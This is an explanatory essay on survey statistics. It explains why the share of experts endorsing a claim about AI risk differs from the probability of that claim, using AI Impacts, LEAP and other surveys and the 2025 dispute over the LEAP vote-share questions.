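# Why the share of experts holding a view is not the probability that it is true

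## What a share of experts and a probability each measure

Surveys of experts usually report their results as percentages of the people who answered. A journalist might write that 40% of experts believe a claim, meaning the number who said yes divided by the number who answered. Many readers will take this to mean that the claim has a 40% chance of being true, but that chance depends on all the evidence about the claim, and expert opinion is only part of that evidence. The share and the probability are sometimes close and often far apart, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

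A *share* is the fraction of surveyed experts who give a certain answer. A *credence* is one person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A *stated position* is an answer without a number, such as "yes", "agree" or "lean towards". A *pooled probability* is a single probability computed from several people's credences by a stated rule, such as averaging. Unlike a share, which describes a group of people, credences and pooled probabilities are estimates of how likely a claim is to be true.

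### How far apart the two can be

Suppose 100 experts each say yes to X if their credence in it is above 0.5 and no otherwise. The share saying yes is 100% if they all have a credence of 0.6, and 0% if they all have a credence of 0.4. The share therefore changes completely when the experts move from leaning mildly towards X to leaning mildly against it. A reader who took the 100% for a probability would conclude that X is certain, although all 100 experts put its probability at 0.6.

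The trouble is that a yes-or-no answer throws away how sure the person was. Some more invented groups of 100, all using the same cut-off, show how loose the connection becomes:

| Credences in the group | Share saying yes | Average credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 at 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| All 100 at 0.4 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 40 at 1, 60 at 0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 75 at 0.52, 25 at 0.04 | 75% | 0.40 |

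Three of these groups have the same average credence, and their shares are 0%, 40% and 75%.

A given share is also compatible with a range of average credences. Suppose 40 of the 100 experts say yes, each with a credence between 0.5 and 1, and the other 60 each have a credence between 0 and 0.5. The average could be as low as just over 0.2, if the 40 are barely above 0.5 and the 60 are at 0, or as high as 0.7, if the 40 are at 1 and the 60 are at 0.5. In general, a share *s* fits any average between *s*/2 and (1 + *s*)/2, a range that always covers half the scale. This assumes that experts say yes when their credence is above 0.5, but the word "believe" doesn't require that cut-off. If they say "I believe X" only when their credence reaches 0.9, a group whose members all have a credence of 0.8 will produce a share of 0%.

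### Three surveys, three kinds of percentage

Real surveys of people who work on AI show the same gap. The best known was run by the Berkeley organisation AI Impacts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues predicted the pace and effects of AI progress. One question told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The 38% is a *threshold share*, the fraction of respondents whose credence is at or above a named level. Reading it as the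 probability of the outcome would give a risk about four times the respondents' mean estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly puts forecasting questions to the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In one question, panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology like credit cards, level 8 one like electricity and level 9 one like agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave level 8 an average probability of 35% in the spring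 of 2026. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, 53% now considered level 8 the most likely outcome. A headline about that round could fairly say either "53% of experts expect AI to matter as much as electricity" or "experts see a 35% chance of it".

Over the nine months, the share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, while the average level they expected rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. This is a milder version of the 0.4 and 0.6 example, in which a small shift in belief can change which outcome many people consider most likely.

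O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers, collected in June and July 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. That figure doesn't measure how likely researchers think such a disaster is. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at one in five can still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already here. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". This goes further than the survey question allows, because respondents could name only one worry, and those who named another could also be concerned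 about existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues object on principle to AI Impacts' approach of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and masks the uncertainty and diversity of their views. The first objection has some merit, since expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting. The second is less convincing, because someone who gives a credence of 0.1 expresses their uncertainty more fully than someone who only names a worry.

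In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That percentage is the share of respondents with a policy preference, and it doesn't translate directly into the probability of anything.

### When a share can serve as the probability

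There are two situations in which a reader may use the share as the probability.

In the first case, every expert is certain one way or the other, and the reader averages their credences with equal weight. Since every credence is 0 or 1, 40 yes answers out of 100 give an average of exactly 0.4. Equal weighting is one of several pooling rules the reader could choose, but the experts must actually be certain. That is an odd thing to hope for, because if 100 people are all certain and they split 40 to 60, at least 40 of them are certain of something false. A reader who knows this has good reason to discount any expert's certainty.

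Experts on the future of AI are mostly uncertain. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Respondents also rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as taking actions to attain power. No more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

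LEAP allows a more direct check. For a yes-or-no claim, with *c* for each expert's credence and *p* for the average of all of them, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *c*(1 − *c*) + variance of *c*

The first part on the right is each expert's own doubt, and the second is the disagreement between experts. The first is zero when every expert is certain, and the second is zero when they all have the same credence. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in LEAP forecasts this way and found that each part made up roughly half of the total across all questions. The panel is therefore well away from the case where every expert is certain and counting the experts on each side would be enough.

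(A share can also equal the average credence by luck. If 40 experts are at 0.7 and 60 are at 0.2, the share is 40% and the average is 0.4. But only someone who has already seen the credences can know this, and that person no longer needs the share.)

The second situation involves track records. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out true. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 40% of the events she calls 40% likely happen. Shares can be tested the same way, by collecting past claims that 40% of experts endorsed and counting how many turned out true. If 40% did, the share is a reasonable probability for the next claim of the same kind, and it hardly matters how the experts reached their views. If only 10% did, 10% is the better estimate. There is no general reason to expect the share to match the frequency, and with good experts there is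 some reason to expect a mismatch, since claims that most of them reject should turn out false more often than a 40% share suggests.

This test needs many past claims that resemble the new one, made by similar experts in similar wording and with clear outcomes. If 20 of 50 past claims came true, chance alone leaves a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side of 40%, so the true rate could easily be 30% or 50%. Weather forecasters can build up records of this size quickly, but a one-off question about the future may have no comparable past claims.

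Human extinction is the extreme case of a forecast that is hard to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the forecast is that everyone will die. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Grace and colleagues acknowledge similar problems with their own survey. They write that there are no established methods for making such judgments well, and they see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters, since the answers to many questions are so spread out that few can be close to the truth. They also note that the average of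 many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, which is a reason to look at the average answer but not to trust the share of experts who hold a view.

Testing forecasters on smaller or nearer events partly gets around the problem. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe the smaller ones. LEAP also includes questions about nearer events. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. With more than seven months of the year left, the forecast already looked too cautious. Such results are some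 evidence of how well the panel judges near-term progress. It is unclear how much they apply to forecasts of extinction, because someone who extrapolates trends well may still misjudge an event with no precedent.

### The extinction estimates of September 2026

Until early September 2026, these distinctions mainly interested people who read survey papers. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, posted a resignation message accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the message had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The figure appeared in headlines,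 including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Other well-known researchers gave similar warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a long-standing figure in AI safety, on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term".

Estimates of this size were new to the public but familiar within the field, where people call them p(doom), for "probability of doom". The mathematician Gowers (2026) noted in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that in some circles even a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. Axios observed that inside a laboratory a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety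 announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

Each of these figures is one person's credence. Together they do not amount to a survey, and they concern different events. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly". The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list estimates of about 50% with no time limit from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The share of these people at 10% or above would be impressive, but it would mostly reflect whom journalists had chosen to quote.

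Some of those quoted put little weight on the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given a range of 10% to 20%, but Scribner also quotes him calling such estimates "a wild guess".

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, next to those of 1,321 researchers. The 10% in its title is a probability, not a share of the models. By the end of 2026, someone following the debate could have seen "more than 10%", "38%", "5%" and "3%" in claims about AI experts and the end of humanity. Only "more than 10%" and "5%" are estimates of how likely a disaster is, the first from one man and the second the median answer of a large group.

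### From a share towards a probability

To get a usable probability from a reported share, a reader first has to know what the percentage counts. A report that 38% of respondents gave a probability above some threshold has to be treated differently from a report that 38% said yes. Some published probabilities also need checking, because the respondents forecast how a panel of experts would vote and the organisers reported the result as the chance of the event. If the experts only stated their positions, the reader then has to work out which credences they could have held.

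The next things to check are the wording of the question and the make-up of the sample, since either can change the figures. The votes can then be used as evidence to calculate how strongly they bear on the claim. The result needs a discount for errors that the experts share, because a hundred people who all rely on the same mistaken assumption provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judges. If the experts gave credences, a pooling rule can combine them without counting votes, though the same discount applies.

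## Find out what the percentage counts

The quickest check on a headline such as "40% of experts" is to ask who is in the 40% and what they did to get there. They may have agreed with a sentence, given a probability above some level or ticked a policy option. Most published figures on what experts think about AI are of one of these kinds:

| What the figure counts | What a reader can get from it | What remains unknown |
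| --- | --- | --- |
| People who agree with a statement | A wide range for the average credence, if the reader knows how sure people must be before they agree | How sure anyone is |
| People at or above a named credence | Firm limits on the average credence | Where the average lies between the limits |
| The median or mean credence | An estimate of the probability, as good as the respondents' judgement | How much the respondents disagree |
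| People who name something as their top worry | How the worry ranks against others | How likely anyone thinks it is |
| People who favour a policy | Support for the policy within the group | How large a risk, if any, lies behind the support |
| People who signed a statement | A minimum number of supporters | What fraction of the group agrees |

Only the median and the mean are themselves probabilities, and they are sometimes given as dates. In a 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, the median respondent was 90% confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, would arrive by 2040. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* gives 2032 as the same respondent's best guess. The pollster sets the level of confidence and the respondent supplies the year, but the answer still expresses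 how likely the respondent thinks AGI is by then.

### Five true headlines from one question

The 2023 AI Impacts question on the long-run effects of AI produced several of these figures at once. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day outdo human workers at every task, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. A journalist could have written any of these headlines about their answers:

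- 38% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.
- 58% of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.
- The median AI researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.
- On average, AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9%.
- 68% of AI researchers think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones.

All five are correct, and none of them means that there is a 38% chance of disaster.

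The first two are threshold shares, and together they nearly give away the median. If 58% of respondents are at 5% or above and 38% are at 10% or above, then 20% are somewhere from 5% up to just under 10%, and the remaining 42% are below 5%. The middle respondent has to be in the 5% to 10% band. The median was in fact 5%, at the very bottom of the band, so at least 8% of respondents must have answered exactly 5%. (That isn't surprising, since people who guess at probabilities like round numbers.)

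Threshold shares are much less informative about the mean. The limits given earlier for a cut-off of 0.5 extend to any threshold. If a share *s* of respondents have a credence of at least *t*, the mean *m* must satisfy

*s* × *t* ≤ *m* ≤ *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*

The 38% headline is consistent with a mean anywhere between about 4% and 44%. Adding the 58% headline narrows the range only slightly, to between 5% and 42%. The actual mean is 9%, close to the bottom of that range.

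A mean of 9% also implies that at most 18% of respondents put an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. A larger share would push the mean above 9% even if everyone else had answered 0.

The mean is higher than the median because a few large answers raise it. If eight of ten researchers said 5%, one said 0% and one said 50%, the median would be 5% and the mean 9%, as in the real survey, but only one in ten would have said at least 10%, compared with 38% in the real survey. So a reader can't work out the share who said at least 10% from the median and the mean.

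It also matters whether a writer uses "average" for the mean or the median. An opinion piece on Common Dreams refers to "the one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". One in six is about 17%, well above the median answer to any of the 2023 survey's questions about extinction or similar outcomes, so it is probably the mean answer to one of them. If so, the researcher in the middle of the group gave a much lower figure.

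The 68% in the headline is the share of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A respondent who gives 51% to good outcomes and 49% to bad ones counts as an optimist, just like one who gives 99% and 1%. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Newspapers could therefore have accurately described the same people as optimists or as people who see a serious risk of catastrophe.

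All of these figures are also conditional on HLMI existing. Someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving, and disaster a 5% chance if it does, is giving a 4% chance that HLMI arrives and disaster follows. The chance of this happening by a particular date is lower still. In the survey's pooled forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, so the 5% is not the chance of a disaster by then.

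*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) handles this well. The paper models a race between AI developers and needs a probability of catastrophe as an input. It cites the AI Impacts results as "medians of 5 to 10 percent" and takes its main input, 75%, from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Its lower case uses 25%, another group's estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. It explains that its input should be higher than ordinary estimates because the model assumes that developers go at full speed. With an input of 75%, a common rule for all developers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with racing, but with 25% the reduction is 21 points. A modeller who mistook the 38% for a probability would get a meaningless result somewhere between the two.

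### "Half of AI researchers"

Probably the best-known claim about AI researchers and extinction comes from the 2022 round of the survey. In their March 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because of our inability to control AI. Later that month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in a New York Times essay that more than 700 academics and researchers had taken part, and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

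The number comes from a single question, in which AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median of the 162 answers was 10%, meaning that at least half of those people answered 10% or more, so the line has a real basis. But the talk left out disempowerment, which makes the outcome sound narrower than it was. The essay included disempowerment but left out the loss of control, and its readers would have assumed that some 700 people had answered.

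AI Impacts also asked a different group of respondents a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances for any reason. The median of the 149 answers was 5%. The broader question includes disasters from loss of control, so the broader event can't be less likely, yet its median was half as large. The respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. But the combination is odd enough that anyone who quotes the 10% should also quote the 5%.

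Nearly all respondents to the 2023 round of the survey answered questions on human extinction, although a common complaint is that only a handful did. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this complaint in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Two types of question mentioned extinction; 97% of respondents answered some version of one, and 95% answered some version of the other. One type came in three versions, and the organisers gave each respondent one at random, so a critic who looks up a single version will find answers from only a fraction of the respondents. The median answer was 5% for most of the questions and 10% for one. Grace concludes that the median view puts the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. One version covers only the next hundred years, but a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

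Grace is right about the number of answers. The same reasoning supports the 2022 figure, because random allocation makes the 162 people a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. Chance alone could move a share of one half by about 8 percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough to support saying "about half".

The word "extinction" is harder to defend because all of these questions also include other outcomes, either severe disempowerment or anything else a respondent considers extremely bad. A person's credence in extinction alone can't be higher than their answer, and it may be much lower. Grace's own summary says "extinction or similar", but people who repeat the figure tend to leave out "or similar".

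In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad, so "half" is at the top of the range. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is hostile and relays the criticism that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present harms, but it accurately reports that half of respondents that year gave extinction a probability of 5% or more. This restates the median answer of 5% as the share of respondents at or above that figure.

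### Agreement and expectation

When people only agree or disagree, there are no credences to average. In the University College London survey of AI researchers, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Leaving out the neutral respondents would raise the share who agreed to 68%. Tech Brew (2025) points out that the question gave no timeline, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree. And because "inevitably" is a strong word, a careful researcher might give AGI a 95% chance and still disagree.

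Predictions without a number have a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts about who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. It found that 46% expect the ability to stay with a few actors, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, with few experts in between. CFR's analysts call this polarisation and think it probably reflects two incompatible views of how AI will develop. They may be right, but the answers only record which outcome each expert expects. An expert who predicts that the ability will spread may be 55% sure of it or 95% sure. The pollster would have to ask how sure the experts are to tell deep disagreement from shared uncertainty.

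IST reported two survey figures that aren't directly comparable. 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. If "expected" means a credence above 50%, the average credence in loss of control must be at least about 16%, while the minimum average for the catastrophe is only 2%. The smaller share implies the higher minimum because its threshold is ten times as high, so the larger share doesn't show that respondents were more worried about the catastrophe. The 40% figure also means that the other 60% put the chance of catastrophe below 5%.

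### Worries and policies

The question on which 3% of researchers named existential risk allowed each respondent only one worry. The shares therefore can't add up to more than 100%, and a new worry can gain share only if others lose it. If a data privacy scandal broke tomorrow, the share naming existential risk could halve without anyone changing their mind about that risk. Surveys that let people choose several worries produce larger percentages. IST asked for three, and 72% of respondents listed the same concern. Comparing that figure with the 3% doesn't show that one group is more anxious than the other. Karanam explains that the London team valued the answers as evidence of how researchers see current risks, not for their predictive power.

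Policy preferences mix beliefs about risk with beliefs about costs. Suppose a slowdown would cost *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a disaster that would cost *L*. Someone who cares only about expected costs will favour the slowdown if their credence *p* in the disaster satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

If a slowdown would halve the risk of a disaster, and the disaster would be 100 times as bad as the slowdown, a credence of just over 2% in the disaster is enough to justify the slowdown. If the disaster would be only five times as bad, the credence must be above 40%. Two researchers who agree on the risk can therefore disagree on the policy. Some may think the risk is high but oppose a slowdown because they expect rivals to ignore it, and others may favour one to protect jobs.

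The November 2026 survey found a majority for slowing or stopping AI development. The summary of Sandle's article takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. It doesn't name the pollster or say how many people were questioned, and it combines two different policies in one figure. Nearly all of the majority may have wanted to slow down, with almost nobody wanting to stop. The question may also have offered a slowdown only on the condition that every country took part, which many people would find easier to support. The pollster's own report should settle these points.

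The difference between this result and the London survey's can't show that opinion has changed, because the two questions set different thresholds. In the London survey, whose responses date from 2024, 40% said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% wanted the fastest possible development. The newer figure, from two years later, is more than half. But a researcher who is happy with the present pace can reject "as quickly as possible" and also oppose slowing down.

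### Signatures

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the first day, and by 19 September *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,386. The count rose 22% because more people signed, and there is no reason to think that anyone's estimate of the risk rose.

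A list of signatures has no denominator. If 5,000 employees had seen the statement and thought about it, 1,171 signatures would be 23% of them. If 100,000 had, it would be about 1%. It is also hard to tell what the people who didn't sign believed, because some never saw the statement and others may have agreed with it but worried about their employer's reaction.

The signatures also don't show how likely each person thinks the risk is. The statement refers to "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control, and a person could sign that while putting the probability at 2% or 60%. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped to attract signatures. The signatories also had different reasons for signing, which a count of signatures hides. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly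 to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI.

Some coverage made the statement sound stronger than it was. Information Age wrote that more than 1,250 AI researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". The signatories were company employees, including a chief executive and a chief strategy officer as well as researchers, and they asked for the means to slow down in case the world needs to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

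A list like this is still good evidence against the claim that nobody who builds AI is worried about losing control of it. A few dozen well-placed names would have been enough for that. Grace makes the same argument for the AI Impacts survey, where even rough guesses showed that researchers were not all confident of safety. To learn whether 1% or 50% of the companies' staff agree with the statement, someone would have to ask a random sample of them.

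## When a forecast of experts' votes is reported as a probability

Some figures published as probabilities are forecasts of how experts will vote. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released the first results from LEAP, its panel of AI experts, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. The question behind this figure asked for a forecast of experts' votes, not the chance of rapid progress.

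Murphy and colleagues asked experts to forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by then, and in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it can write a prize-worthy novel and finish years of research in months or even days. The average forecasts were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The middle half of the experts answered between 10% and 30% for rapid.

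Two forum writers objected to how the institute presented this. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first pointed out that the institute had left out the words "best match". AI that falls somewhat short of the rapid scenario could still resemble it more than the other two scenarios, so "rapid is the best match" is a weaker claim than "the rapid scenario comes true". Connacher Murphy, the paper's lead author, quickly accepted this. Bouchard then added that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it will both answer 30%.

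Murphy had defended presenting the answers as probabilities. A writer known as titotal raised the issue with the institute, which had corrected the paper by early December. In the new wording, the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

### Three questions behind one number

The dispute involved three different questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
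- How likely is it that most of the panel will say "rapid"?
- What share of the panel will say "rapid"?

The institute asked what share of panelists would choose a scenario. In footnotes, it described that share as the probability that panelists would choose the scenario, and it reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

An example from titotal, which reduces the options to "rapid" and "not rapid", shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose an expert's credence in rapid progress is 23%. She thinks that the panel will mostly say "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will mostly say "rapid" is then

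0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

So she should give 36% as the chance of that verdict, although she puts the chance of rapid progress at only 23%. If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, she would answer 28%. Both answers are too high as probabilities of rapid progress because she expects progress not to be rapid, which makes a mistaken "rapid" verdict more likely than a mistaken "not rapid" one.

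### From an expected share back to a credence

The share works in a similar way, but the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. For questions like this one it uses squared error, which is the square of the gap between the answer and the true figure. If *S* is the share of the panel that eventually says "rapid", an expert who answers *x* can expect a penalty of

E[(*S* − *x*)²] = Var(*S*) + (E[*S*] − *x*)²

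The expert has no control over the first term on the right and can make the second zero by answering with the average share she expects. Let *p* be her credence in rapid progress, *h* the share she expects to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *f* the share she expects if it isn't. Her best answer is

*x* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and, as long as *h* and *f* differ, her credence is

*p* = (*x* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

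The institute collected *x* but not *h* or *f*. Here is what an answer of 23% would mean for some invented values:

| Share expected to say "rapid" if it is (*h*) | Share expected to say "rapid" if it isn't (*f*) | Credence behind an answer of 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to what the panelists had in mind, but the first one, in which the whole panel agrees on what happened, is hard to believe. Murphy said some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to human-level AI. People who read the same description so differently probably won't vote unanimously in 2030.

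With three scenarios the distortion may be smaller, since most disagreements will probably be between neighbouring scenarios. Suppose every panelist expects the following. If progress is rapid, 80% of the panel will say so and the rest will say "moderate". If it is moderate, 70% will say so and the rest will split evenly between the other two. If it is slow, 75% will say so and the rest will say "moderate". The reported averages then correspond to average credences of about 18% for rapid, 55% for moderate and 26% for slow. The 23% would be too high, but only by about 5 points. (If panelists differ in the votes they expect, the average answers aren't enough to work out the average credences.)

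### Would anyone answer this way?

In another of titotal's examples, the panel has 57 members, and an expert with a credence of 23% expects 49 votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The expected number of votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21, which is 37% of the panel. (The post has 20 votes and 35%.) If the institute scored by absolute error, the unsquared gap between the forecast and the actual vote, the best answer would be the median outcome. This is 13 votes, because the expert thinks there is a 77% chance of exactly 13. (The post has 11.)

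Thirteen votes out of 57 is 23%, which matches the expert's credence only by coincidence. If forecasts were scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 13 for any credence below 50% and 49 for any credence above it, so her answer would show only which side of 50% she was on.

Bouchard's main example is a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again by then. An eruption is hard to miss, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard argued that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should therefore answer 100%, and someone who gives it 49% should answer 0%. That would be right under absolute error. Under squared error the best answers are 51% and 49%, so here the institute's method recovers the credence exactly. This works only because everyone will agree on what happened, and only if the respondents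 know how to answer under the scoring rule.

Few LEAP panelists probably worked this out. The scenarios took up several pages, and the instructions also asked respondents to select the scenario that best represented their own views. One superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and the formula can't separate them. The more panelists gave their own probability instead of answering the question as worded, the closer the institute's original headline was to the truth.

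### Vote shares and chances of winning

Bouchard compared the mistake to misreading an election forecast. If a forecaster predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning could be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%. The chance depends on how far the forecast could be off. In a two-candidate race decided by the popular vote, a forecast share of 55% gives the leader about a 95% chance of winning if forecast errors follow a bell curve with a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 percentage points. If the typical error is 10 points, the chance is about 69%.

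An expert who expects 23% of the panel to say "rapid" may be sure that the share will be very close to 23%, in which case there is almost no chance that "rapid" gets a majority. Or she may think there is nearly a 46% chance that just over half the panel will say "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Her expected share is 23% in both cases, so that figure is compatible with any chance of a majority from 0% to just under 46%.

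Even the LEAP paper, whose 23 authors included specialists in forecasting, published a vote share as a probability. In December 2025 the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still repeating that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. The 23% was a forecast of how many people would pick that scenario as the best of three descriptions, but he presented it as the chance that the scenario would come true. He also dropped the comparison with the other two scenarios, writing that the world would "closely mirror" this one where the original had "most closely mirrors".

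### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute chose its question partly because it wants to find out who forecasts well, which requires answers it can score. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can ask the panel and count the votes. Murphy also argued that the question draws on the wisdom of crowds, and some researchers do use people's predictions of each other's answers to get closer to the truth. Murphy's coauthor Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens, but whose prediction of his colleagues' answers is still useful.

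These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify calling the answers the chance of rapid progress. Bob's forecast also mixes his view of AI with his view of his colleagues. He might answer 50% because he thinks rapid progress has an even chance of happening and expects the panel to recognise it if it does. Or he might think half the panel will say "rapid" whatever AI can do by then.

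Karger also argued that the mistake made little difference because several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings. That is a fair defence of the paper as a whole, and titotal agreed that the other results could stand. But by titotal's count, only two to five of the paper's 18 questions were about AI progress in a broad sense, and many readers probably cared most about the answer affected by the mistake.

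As a replacement, titotal suggested asking panelists for:

- their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress
- the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of the panel that will recognise each scenario if it happens

The first would have been enough to avoid the mistake. The institute can't score it, but the same LEAP survey already included an unscored question about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, with prizes for the best explanations. The second is easy to score. The third is harder to score than titotal suggests, because someone would have to decide which scenario really happened, and the survey asked about the panel to avoid that decision.

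### Later surveys

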